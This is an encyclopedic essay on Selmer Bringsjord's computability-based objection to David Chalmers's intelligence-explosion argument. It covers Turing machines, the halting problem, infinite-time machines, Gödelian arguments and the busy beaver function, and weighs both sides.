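# Bringsjord's objection that belief in the singularity is logically brittle

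## What argument for an intelligence explosion did Bringsjord attack?

An intelligence explosion, also called the singularity, is a rapid rise to intelligence far beyond the human level, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned this idea into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who doubted the conclusion would have to say which step fails. Two years later Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, answered that at least one premise has to be false. He argued from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can compute, that ordinary computers can never create machines that exceed the limits of all ordinary computers.

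Bringsjord's paper, "Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle", appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (volume 19, number 7–8, 2012), which had also published Chalmers's article. His research group's publication list (RAIR Lab, 2022) credits the paper to him alone. It also includes two papers he wrote with colleagues that year on hypercomputation, which is computation that no ordinary computer can perform, so the objection drew on a subject he was already working on.

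The paper was one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about seven of the 26 as wholehearted sceptics and thought that only three of those, including Bringsjord, had engaged with the argument in detail. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) also argued in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* that belief in the singularity rests on faith. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) names Selmer Bringsjord as the author of the "No" side in a proposed debate book.

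### Chalmers's three premises

The core idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one such task, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

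To make this precise, Chalmers uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Equivalence premise: AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension premise: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
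3. Amplification premise: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Conclusion: AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

The time spans are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means one "before long" plus two "soon after"s. Other writers had been bolder. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

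A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, in that people or the machines themselves might not want to create successors, or might actively prevent it. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are more likely. Defeaters only block the use of a capacity that already exists. If they included anything that prevents a singularity, the argument's conclusion would be the empty claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. A proof that machines lack the capacity would instead refute a premise, and Bringsjord claims to have such a refutation.

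Chalmers also initially assumes that we can measure intelligence and compare it across systems. A machine that does the same things faster does not count as more intelligent. The choice of scale matters because, on a suitably compressed scale such as a logarithmic one, the same series of machines might never reach the required level. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements about which systems are more intelligent than others.

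### Why believe the premises?

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. People will before long be able to emulate this machine by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and a system that behaves that way would be an AI. To support the claim that emulation will be possible, Chalmers says that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes.

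One objection to that claim is that the brain might do something no computer can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued along these lines. Chalmers thinks their arguments fail, but he also has a reply that does not depend on refuting them. He points out that the singularity idea does not require an AI to be a classical computational system, or a computational system at all. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm. If so, engineers could in principle build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. A more serious threat to the premise is the possibility that the brain is not mechanical at all, for instance because a nonphysical mind steers it in ways nobody can reproduce. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

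Another objection is that an emulation might behave intelligently without consciousness or understanding. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had either.

Chalmers's second argument for the equivalence premise is based on evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. After several commentators raised difficulties for this argument, Chalmers made it secondary to his argument from emulation.

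The extension premise depends on an extendible method, which is a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers notes, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible, because their programs and algorithms can usually be improved. Brain emulation is harder to extend because, past a certain point, a more faithful copy of a human brain is no more intelligent than the original. The method that best supports the first premise therefore does not by itself support the second. Chalmers answers that emulated brains would still speed up the search for an extendible method, by running on faster hardware, by working in large clusters, or by showing researchers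 how cognition works.

Chalmers uses the amplification premise to put Good's reasoning in a stricter form. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, human or artificial, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. For each later step, let AIₙ₊₁ be a system that AIₙ creates and that exceeds AIₙ in intelligence by at least δ. The argument is by mathematical induction. AI₁ exists, and whenever AIₙ exists, AIₙ₊₁ will follow, absent defeaters. The chain therefore continues indefinitely, and some system in it is AI++.

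The argument depends almost entirely on the step from AIₙ to AIₙ₊₁. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The minimum step δ keeps the gains from shrinking toward zero. Without it, if the first machine improved on its creator by 10%, the next on the first by 5%, and so on, with the gain halving every time, each machine would be more intelligent than the one before, but none would ever get more than about 21% past the starting point. Chalmers names such diminishing returns as one way the thesis might fail. He also allows δ to be a ratio, with AI++ set at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. At a steady 10% per generation, 49 generations would then be enough, so the thesis need not hold for all possible systems or all the way to infinity.

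Some people doubt that there is any single thing called intelligence, and for them Chalmers restates the argument without it. Take any capacity G that one can compare between systems. Write G(x) for the amount of it that system x has, and G′(x) for the largest amount that x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, relative to humans, on two conditions:

- G′(human) > G(human), so that people can create something with more of G than they have themselves.
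- Among the systems that descend from that first creation, whenever one has r times as much G as another, its G′ is at least r times as large too.

If people create a system with δ times their own G, that system can create one with at least δ times its own, and after n generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability. The result is interesting only if increasing G also increases some other capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to reason or do science. In the original argument, intelligence is both G and H. The restated argument succeeds or fails separately for each choice of G, since a capacity will never explode if systems cannot create others with more of it than they have.

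### Turing machines and the halting problem

Bringsjord's objection depends on a limit on every ordinary computer, however large or fast. Mathematicians state the limit in terms of Turing machines, simple abstract devices that Alan Turing first described in 1936–7 and Alonzo Church named, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a finite program determines what the head writes, which way it moves, and which state the machine enters next.

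This is crude, but it appears to capture everything people mean by following a procedure mechanically. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, calls this identification Turing's thesis and explains that it turns results about Turing machines into absolute limits on computing agents. More memory or more processors let a computer finish sooner or take on larger cases, but they don't let it solve any problem that a Turing machine couldn't solve given enough time and tape. In this sense, a laptop, a data centre and a neural network running on either are all Turing-level. This level is labelled M2 in the exchange between Chalmers and Bringsjord.

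The best-known problem beyond M2 is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. A solution would be useful because, for example, one could write a short program that looks for a sixth Fermat prime (a prime of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1, of which five are known) and stops when it finds one. Deciding whether that program halts would settle whether a sixth exists, with no need to wait for the search.

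No Turing machine can do this in general. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short proof, which works by contradiction. Suppose that some program D does decide halting: given any program and any input, D always finishes with a correct yes or no. Now write a new program q that uses D as a part. Programs are just strings of symbols, so q can take another program p as its input. It then proceeds as follows:

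- q asks D whether p would halt if p received its own text as input.
- If D answers yes, q enters an endless loop.
- If D answers no, q stops at once.

Suppose q receives its own text as input. If q halts, then D must have output yes, which makes q loop forever. If q does not halt, then D must have output no, which makes q halt. Both cases are contradictory. Building q from D takes only routine programming, so the assumption that D exists must be false.

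The theorem rules out a single Turing-level method that always finishes and always correctly determines whether a program halts. It is still easy to see that some programs halt and others never will, and running a program that halts for long enough will show that it does. Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing, whom textbooks commonly credit with the theorem, never mentions halting in his 1936 paper. The logician Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved that an equivalent problem, whether a program will ever print a given symbol, is undecidable.

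### Machines beyond Turing's limit

A super-Turing machine, at the level labelled M3, can compute something no Turing machine can. Logicians can study such machines without building them, and have defined many. One example is the infinite-time Turing machine, which Jeffrey Kidder defined in 1989 and Hamkins and Lewis worked out in full in *Infinite Time Turing Machines* (2000).

An infinite-time Turing machine has the same hardware as an ordinary Turing machine and also runs a finite program, but it can run for longer. An ordinary machine passes through steps 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no stage beyond them even if it never halts. An infinite-time machine continues to a stage called ω, which comes after all the finite steps, and then to ω + 1, ω + 2 and beyond. At ω, the head returns to the first cell and the machine enters a "limit" state. Each cell whose symbol had settled by some finite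 step keeps that symbol, and each cell that kept switching between 0 and 1 without end shows a 1.

This is enough to solve the ordinary halting problem. Given a program p and an input, the infinite-time machine simulates p step by step. If the simulated run halts, the machine writes "yes" and stops. If the run never halts, the machine enters the limit state after infinitely many steps and writes "no". An ordinary computer could store and print the whole program for this procedure but couldn't carry it out, because it has no stage ω.

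Infinitely many steps would fit into one second if the first took half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Hamkins, in *Infinite time Turing machines* (2002), also describes a proposal from relativity theory. A traveller circles the Earth ever closer to the speed of light while generations of graduate students on the ground search for a number with some property, and they would radio the traveller if they found one. A finite time for the traveller can correspond to an infinite time on the ground. Hamkins and Lewis leave the question of whether anything physical could compute this way to physicists, because they are interested in what is mathematically possible.

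Hamkins shows that infinite-time machines also have limits, since none can decide, for every infinite-time program and input, whether the computation halts. The self-referential argument that shows ordinary computers can't solve their own halting problem also applies to infinite-time machines.

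## Can ordinary computers create machines that compute more than they can?

Bringsjord's main argument applies the limit on Turing machines to the whole chain of machines that Chalmers imagines, from human-level AI to superintelligence. It uses the two levels introduced above, M2 (Turing-level) and M3 (super-Turing). Judging by the numbering, there is also a lower level, M1, presumably for machines weaker than a Turing machine. In a reply to Bringsjord, Rapaport lists several such "sub-Turing" devices, including the finite-state automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on.

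The steps below follow the summary that Chalmers gives in his reply, which mentions only M2 and M3:

1. Human-level AI will be an ordinary computer, at level M2.
2. A machine at M2 can never create a machine at M3.
3. So every machine in the chain that starts from this AI, however long the chain, falls short of M3.
4. AI++ would have to be at M3.
5. So the chain never reaches AI++, and at least one of Chalmers's premises is false.

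The extension premise is false if AI+ already needs super-Turing power, and the amplification premise is false if only AI++ needs it. The word "brittle" in the paper's title would suit an argument in which one theorem is enough to defeat the case for AI++, whatever engineers later build, though Chalmers doesn't discuss the word.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, and step 1 describes the kind of AI most people have in mind. The dispute is mainly about steps 2 and 4.

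### What the halting proof rules out

Step 2 has a real theorem behind it. Suppose that some Turing machine T could print an ordinary program D that decides halting. Then one could build a machine that takes any program p and input x and does the following:

- It runs T until T has printed D.
- It runs D on p and x.
- It gives D's answer as its own.

Running two Turing-machine computations one after the other is itself a Turing-machine computation. The combined machine would therefore be a Turing machine that decides halting, which is impossible, so T cannot exist.

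D alone would already be an impossible machine, so the argument needs the combined machine only when T prints a different program for each question. For any single p and x, a correct program exists, because either "print yes" or "print no" gives the right answer. But the combined machine shows that no Turing machine can always print the right one of the two.

Adding generations doesn't let machines compute more. If T prints a program that prints another program, and so on, a single Turing machine can run all of them in order. Given enough time and tape, the first machine could have computed anything the last program can. Learning from a finite amount of data doesn't help either, because a programmer could have written the same data into the original program.

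Bringsjord and his colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu state a more general version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry, where they write that a computing machine at one level "cannot possibly create" a machine at a higher level. For example, they say that a linear-bounded automaton, which is a Turing machine whose tape is limited in proportion to the length of its input, can't create a full Turing machine.

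### What counts as creating a machine?

Whether that example is true depends on what "creating" a machine means. A Turing machine's program is a finite table, which a linear-bounded automaton can print if its input is long enough to leave room, so the example is false if creating a machine means writing out its program. The example is true if creating a machine means being able to carry out all of its computations, because the automaton can't do everything that the printed program would do on an unlimited tape.

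The same goes for the step from M2 to M3. A Turing machine could print the short program that an infinite-time Turing machine uses to decide halting, but we lack the hardware to run it.

The theorem therefore rules out an M2 machine producing a program that makes ordinary hardware super-Turing, but it doesn't settle whether an M2 machine could create super-Turing hardware. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that the idea of one class of machines creating a more powerful class is "not a transparent one", and complain that neither Good nor Chalmers gives a rigorous account of it. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to step 2.

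The companion chapter, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello (2012), gives a related argument that states the assumption as a separate premise. The premise is that the process of creating artificial intelligent machines "is itself at the level of Turing-computable functions". Given that premise, the impossibility is easy to prove. But assembling a physical object isn't obviously the computation of a function at all, so the premise needs its own argument.

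Chalmers makes this point in the second of his four replies. He says computability theory excludes only creation that uses the AI's internal resources plus digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains non-computational processes that the AI can observe and manipulate, the AI could use them to build a super-Turing machine. Its outputs would still be Turing-computable, for instance a list of commands to a robot arm, but physical processes outside the computer would turn those commands into the machine.

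Hamkins's relativistic traveller illustrates how an ordinary computer might set up an arrangement that computes more than the computer itself can. The computer could steer the ship and run the search on the ground, since neither job requires more than M2. If the arrangement worked, its super-Turing power would come from the way time passes for the traveller.

Chalmers's reply works against step 2 as a claim of logic, but it is weaker against step 2 as a claim about the actual world, because it depends on nature containing super-Turing processes that a machine could use, and nobody has found one. An M2 machine would also have trouble verifying a supposed halting device it had built. It could confirm a correct "halts" by running the program, but it has no general way to confirm "never halts", so it might build an M3 machine and be unable to establish that it had done so.

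If no such processes exist in nature, nobody will ever build an M3 machine, and step 2 is true for all practical purposes. Whether the argument succeeds then depends on step 4.

### Does superintelligence need a super-Turing machine?

Chalmers first replies that "intelligence does not supervene on computational class", meaning that two systems in the same class can differ greatly in intelligence. If people are at M2, then M2 already includes a range of intelligence from mice through apes and ordinary people to Einstein. Chalmers adds that Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is close to the highest intelligence possible in M2, so AI+ and AI++ may both fit in M2 as well.

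The reply fits the definition of AI++ closely. That definition uses the gap between a mouse and the most intelligent human as its measure, and on Chalmers's assumption both belong to M2. The size of the gap is therefore no evidence for a change of class, though this doesn't prove that an equally large gap exists above the most intelligent human.

Someone might still accept step 4 because they treat the human level as special. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a reason some experts do so. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly the functions that a Turing machine can. That seems to equate human-level intelligence with a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine. Anything above the human level would then have to compute more than a Turing machine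 can.

This equation makes far too many things equally intelligent. A cheap laptop with unlimited storage would also be a universal Turing machine, as would a patient ten-year-old with a rulebook and enough paper, so both would count as Einstein's equals. This measure doesn't fit ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent than whom, and Chalmers restricts his argument to measures that do.

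A defender of Bringsjord could argue that the step from mouse to human is a change of class. A person, unlike a mouse, can follow any written program, so perhaps mice belong in M1. If AI++ must exceed people as people exceed mice, perhaps it must be a class above people. This seems to be the best case for step 4, but Chalmers's definition requires an equally large gap in intelligence, not necessarily one of the same kind. The difference between the ten-year-old and Einstein is also large, and it involves no change of class.

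Wiedermann (2012) does rank intelligence by class, describing an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems and reserving "superintelligence" for the levels above the human one. But Wiedermann's upper bound for human-level intelligence, a class of problems called Σ₂, includes problems that no Turing machine can solve. The hierarchy therefore offers little support to an argument that starts from human-level AI at M2.

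Even on the halting problem, M2 has no best machine. Take any program H that answers halting questions and is never wrong, though on some questions it runs forever without answering. The halting proof gives a recipe for improving it:

- Write a program q that takes a program p and asks H whether p halts on its own text. If H answers yes, q loops forever. If H answers no, q stops.
- Give q its own text. H can't answer yes, since q would then loop, and it can't answer no, since q would then stop. Either answer would be wrong, and H is never wrong.
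- So H gives no answer, q waits forever, and the correct answer is that q does not halt.
- Write a program H′ that gives this answer for q and otherwise does whatever H does.

H′ is never wrong, and it answers every question that H answers plus one more. The recipe is mechanical, so an ordinary computer can carry it out, then apply it to H′, and so on without end. Every program in the series is at M2, and each decides more cases than the one before.

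This series is not an intelligence explosion, because each step adds a single answer of little use, and Chalmers's argument needs gains that don't shrink in importance. But it shows that "no M2 machine can create an M3 machine" is a much weaker statement than "no M2 machine can create a better M2 machine". Bringsjord's theorem is for the weaker statement, which an intelligence explosion within M2 would not contradict.

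### What would superhuman intelligence consist in?

The best rejoinder comes from the companion chapter, in which Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello write L(M) for the level of intelligence of a machine M and assume for the sake of argument that people are machines too. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's argument must think it probable that machines will arrive with L(AI+) greater than L(human). They say that knowing this requires knowing what the difference consists in. They searched the literature for "even an atom of an account" of it and found nothing.

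They want to distinguish the classes of machine by the functions each can compute, and they reject other answers. For example, a superintelligent machine might play better chess than any person, solve more cases of the propositional satisfiability problem (deciding whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true) in a reasonable time, or score higher on intelligence tests. Their first objection is that this is only speed, which Chalmers agrees is not enough. An algorithm for perfect chess has been known for a long time, so aliens who could run it on very fast hardware wouldn't impress them much.

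Their second objection is that AI research is already producing machines of this sort, and nobody regards them as a leap beyond human intelligence. They expected computers to soon be able to coordinate every vehicle on the planet in real time, but thought that such machines would still be "just fast processors". They said the same about access to information, arguing that a machine that read everyone's email could stop crimes before they happened but would have no fundamentally new ability. Bringsjord still held this view in 2022. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord*, he called predictions based on speed "some kind of hardware fetish" and said that the hard part is finding out which processes to run.

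This demand is partly reasonable, because Chalmers's amplification premise needs each machine to exceed the last by a minimum amount, and it is difficult to test a claim about amounts of something that nobody can describe. But people can often recognise a difference before they can describe it. Chess players knew who the strong players were long before anyone had a good theory of chess skill. By insisting on a difference in computable functions, the three authors also assume the link between intelligence and computational class that Chalmers's first reply denies. Ordinary judgements of intelligence are largely about what a system can do with limited time and memory, limits that computability theory deliberately leaves out. Perfect chess, for example, is computable, but no person or machine can play it in practice.

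The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "singularity", answered the demand in a commentary printed with the chapter. He agrees that the software of 2012 would be an absurd candidate for superintelligence however fast it ran, but thinks this is the wrong comparison. In his view, the hard thing to accept is that a computer could run an intellect equivalent to a human one at all, and a fairly good criterion for that is Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. If a machine that passes the test were then run much faster, the result would be what Vinge called "weak superhumanity" in 1993. He called it "weak" because he believed that there would be a lot more to superhuman intelligence than this.

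Such a machine, running at a thousand times human speed, would do a thousand years of human thinking in one year. That difference is definite and as easy to specify as the test itself. Speed alone isn't quite what Chalmers's argument needs, since he stipulates that doing the same things faster is not being more intelligent. It could still help indirectly, because a thousand years of thinking might well include discovering better ways to think.

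As a challenge, the three authors also wrote in the chapter that no computer in 2012 could take a standard mathematical specification of an arbitrary function on the natural numbers and return a program that computes it, even for functions as simple as those in introductory programming classes. Vinge thought that this sounded achievable with the computers of the day. Language models now routinely do this for functions at the introductory level.

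Ordinary computers can now do part of the challenge, but no M2 machine can do the fully general version. Suppose the specified function is always 1 if a given program p halts and always 0 if it doesn't. Some very short program computes that function, but a machine that could always find the right one would solve the halting problem.

Mathematics offers further evidence of what Turing-level machines can do. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (the forum LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Fewer had been resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the most in any earlier year was four.

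The AI systems behind this wave run on ordinary computers, so everything they did is within M2. We already knew that an M2 machine could solve any problem that has a proof from standard axioms, because a simple program can list every possible proof in order of length and check each one until it finds one that works. But that search could take impractically long. These results show that M2 machines can settle such problems in a practical amount of time, including some that mathematicians had long failed to settle. On these problems, at least, human mathematicians had not been close to the limit of what M2 allows. The results don't show how much room is left, or that it is enough for a gap as wide as the one between a mouse and Einstein.

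## Do human minds compute more than any ordinary computer?

In his main argument, Bringsjord grants that human-level AI will exist and disputes what is supposed to come after it. In a secondary argument, he disputes that human-level AI is possible. As Chalmers summarizes it, people are at M3 while AI stays at M2, so AI can never reach the human level. The equivalence premise would then be false, and the chain of ever more intelligent machines would never start.

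The argument must also assume that the process of building AI stays at M2, since otherwise people with super-Turing minds might build super-Turing machines. It must further assume that human-level intelligence requires the extra computing power, which doesn't follow from people having it. A person can meet only finitely many distinguishable situations in a lifetime. A lookup table could in principle list the person's response to every possible history of up to, say, 120 years, and an ordinary computer with enough memory could use it. The table would be enormous, but some M2 machine would behave just as the person does, and Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour.

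Bringsjord could answer that we should judge human minds by what people could do with unlimited time, just as logicians give Turing machines unlimited tape. But Chalmers's premise is about matching an average human, and no actual human has unlimited time.

### Does it matter that the premise isn't certain?

The companion chapter makes a weaker claim. It asks readers to suppose that people are information-processing machines more powerful than Turing machines (perhaps infinite-time Turing machines), and that both AI and the process of creating it work at the Turing level. The three authors say that these suppositions are consistent with one another and together imply that AI never reaches the human level. They conclude only that the equivalence premise is not certain.

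That conclusion is correct, but almost any claim about the future is uncertain in this sense. It isn't certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, because one can describe a catastrophe that destroys it tonight without contradicting oneself. To show that the premise is improbable, the authors would need to show that their suppositions are likely to be true, and to show that it is false, they would need to show that the suppositions are true.

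Chalmers never claimed the premise was certain. In his reply, he estimates that it will take one century to simulate the brain's cells and their connections very well, another to simulate whatever structure remains, and a third to simulate the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" but thinks they are reasonable.

An argument with merely probable premises can still support its conclusion. If someone gives each of Chalmers's three premises a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion has at least a 70% chance, because the chances of error add up to at most 30%. Now suppose that this person had overlooked the chapter's scenario and decides that it has a 5% chance of being true. The equivalence premise loses at most five percentage points, and the conclusion still has at least a 65% chance. At 60%, the scenario would make the premise more likely false than true.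 So the size of the problem depends on how likely it is that people are at M3. (The weaker claim has another use in the chapter, where it supports the charge that belief in the singularity rests on faith.)

### Gödelian arguments

In his third reply, Chalmers says he sees little reason to think people are at M3. He notes that Bringsjord's 2012 paper gives no argument for this claim, and that Bringsjord has elsewhere appealed to Gödelian arguments, which Chalmers thinks fail.

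Lucas published the best-known argument of this kind in 1961. It starts from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic has a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel showed how to construct such a sentence, G, which amounts to the claim that the system cannot prove G. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas concluded that for any consistent machine that does arithmetic, people can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

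Rapaport gives a standard objection. People can see only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. To conclude that G is true, they would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to model a human mathematician. The recipe above for improving a halting program H has the same limitation, because it gives a correct new answer only provided that H is never wrong. A computer can also follow the recipe as well as a person can.

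Penrose tried to avoid this objection in his book *Shadows of the Mind* by starting from what mathematicians know about themselves. Suppose a mathematician knows that her reasoning is a formal system F. She also knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning it never leads to a false conclusion. She can then work out that F remains sound when she adds the statement "I am F", and that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, although it should prove everything she can work out from that statement. Penrose concluded that she is not F.

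In a 1995 review of the book, *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers argued that the trouble comes from the assumption that she knows she is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction without any mention of machines:

- Let S be the sentence "I will never accept S".
- Suppose she accepts S. Since she is sound, S is true, so she never accepts it. This is a contradiction, so she never accepts S.
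- But that is exactly what S says. She has just proved S, so she accepts it.

Any reasoner who can follow these steps and is sure of her own soundness reaches a contradiction, whether or not she is a computer. Penrose therefore can't attribute his contradiction to the assumption that the mind is a machine.

Koellner, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examined Penrose's argument in a formal system that can express its notions of truth and provability, and found it invalid there. Gödel had more cautiously concluded that either no machine can capture the mind or some mathematical questions are absolutely undecidable. Koellner showed that his system proves this statement but can neither prove nor refute either half of it. This result neither supports nor counts against Bringsjord's view that people are at M3.

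Bringsjord can answer Chalmers by agreeing that Penrose's argument fails. In *A Refutation of Penrose's Godelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence* (2000), Bringsjord concluded that the argument at best commits one of three fallacies, one of which is begging the question. He and Michael Zenzen repeated the criticism in *Superminds: People Harness Hypercomputation, and More* (2003). Bringsjord's own case for human hypercomputation therefore has to rest on something other than Penrose's argument.

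### Reasoning about the infinite

Part of that case is that mathematicians reason about infinite objects. Bringsjord (2009), in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, points out that people have defined hypercomputers and proved theorems about them. He says they do so with formal schemes that "cannot even be directly represented" in the languages available to Turing machines.

Infinitary logic, for example, allows sentences with infinitely many parts, such as "every number is 0, or 1, or 2, or …". No computer can store the whole sentence, but mathematicians can't write it out either. They use a finite description of it and give finite proofs about it, and a computer can store that description and check those proofs. Bringsjord expects AI researchers to say that they will find a way to re-express such schemes without losing meaning, and his short paper doesn't show that they can't. He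 would need to show that mathematicians grasp something the finite description leaves out, and that this lets them compute something a Turing machine can't.

Bringsjord also offered what he called empirical evidence. Descartes had predicted that no machine would ever use language as people do, or act as well as people do in all the situations of life, and Bringsjord wrote in 2009 that the prediction still stood. Language models have since made the part about language hard to defend. Even in 2009, the absence of such machines was weak evidence for hypercomputation, because engineers can fail to build a machine for many reasons other than its being impossible.

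Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2004) give another argument in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*. It starts from the fact that no Turing machine could possibly solve the halting problem. According to a review of the paper, they then say we can imagine a person carrying out infinitely many steps in a finite time, so this is at least logically possible. If a person could possibly do what no Turing machine could possibly do, then people are not Turing machines.

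We can also imagine a laptop speeding up in the same way. An infinite-time Turing machine is an ordinary program with more time to run, so the argument would show that laptops hypercompute too. Bringsjord might reply that the imagined laptop would no longer be an ordinary computer, but the imagined person might likewise differ from actual people.

### The busy beaver argument

Bringsjord's most detailed argument uses the busy beaver function, Σ(n), which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The function is defined using all Turing machines that have n states and use only the symbols 0 and 1. Each machine starts on a tape of all 0s. Some never halt, and Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s that any of the others leaves on the tape when it halts. Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, lists the first four values as 1, 4, 6 and 13. For n = 5, he cites a machine that halts after 47,176,870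 steps and leaves 4,098 ones, so Σ(5) is at least 4,098.

In *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006), Bringsjord, Owen Kellett and six colleagues use this function against computationalism, the view that people are Turing machines. As Hertel presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that every person is a Turing machine whose complexity is at most some fixed number k.
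2. If people can compute Σ(n), they can eventually compute Σ(n + 1).
3. People have computed the first few values, so they can eventually compute Σ(n) for every n.
4. No Turing machine of complexity at most k can do this.
5. So the supposition is false.

Step 4 is a theorem. Suppose a machine m with k states could compute every value of Σ. We could then build a new machine that writes a large number n on a blank tape, runs m to find Σ(n), and prints Σ(n) + 1 ones. When n is large, writing it takes far fewer than n states, and k is fixed, so the new machine has fewer than n states in total. But it prints more ones than any n-state machine can. So m must fail from some point on, and a larger k only moves that point further out.

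The argument therefore depends on step 2. In a 2005 draft, its authors say that they intend it to be "formidable, not conclusive".

People have since taken the step from four to five. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge announced a proof that the 47,176,870-step machine is the five-state champion. This makes Σ(5) equal to 4,098, the first new value in more than 40 years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, which the group published in 2025, gives the details. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General methods dealt with almost all of them, people wrote separate proofs for a handful, and the proof-checking program Coq verified the whole thing.

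This fits step 2, but computationalism predicts it as well. A Turing machine can get many values right before it fails, and for a machine as complex as a human brain, the point of failure could be far beyond five. No single value could show that people hypercompute, because a very short program can print 4,098. An ordinary computer can also check the whole proof, and the exhaustive search through proofs described earlier would eventually have found it.

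Some of Bringsjord's allies reached a different conclusion from earlier work on the fifth Busy Beaver value. In *A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem*, a master's thesis that Bringsjord supervised, Kellett (2005) studied a version in which each instruction either writes a symbol or moves the head, but not both. His programs could not determine whether 98 five-state machines halt. He judged from diagrams of their behaviour that none does, and claimed that this visual reasoning goes beyond what a Turing machine can do. His main evidence was that a person can see at once that a pattern will repeat forever but may need hours or days to write a proof.

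That shows that seeing a pattern and writing a proof are different processes, but not that either is uncomputable. Rapaport points out that AI only has to reach the results of human thinking, by whatever method. The 2024 proof is for the standard version of the problem, so it doesn't settle Kellett's 98 machines. But it shows that ordinary proofs can settle five-state machines that programs had failed to settle for decades.

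Hertel's results fit computationalism at least as well. Known methods had left 1,676,482 five-state machines undecided, and he showed that 1,468,620 of them never halt. He presented this as new evidence that human minds hypercompute, but he got the result by having a computer find patterns and produce proofs by induction.

The sixth value is much harder to find. In 2024 contributors to the Busy Beaver Challenge found a six-state machine, named Antihydra, that in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down each time. It halts if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Nobody could then prove that this never happens. By mid-2025 the collaboration had also shown that another six-state machine halts only after more steps than a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536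 2s. Σ(6) was still unknown.

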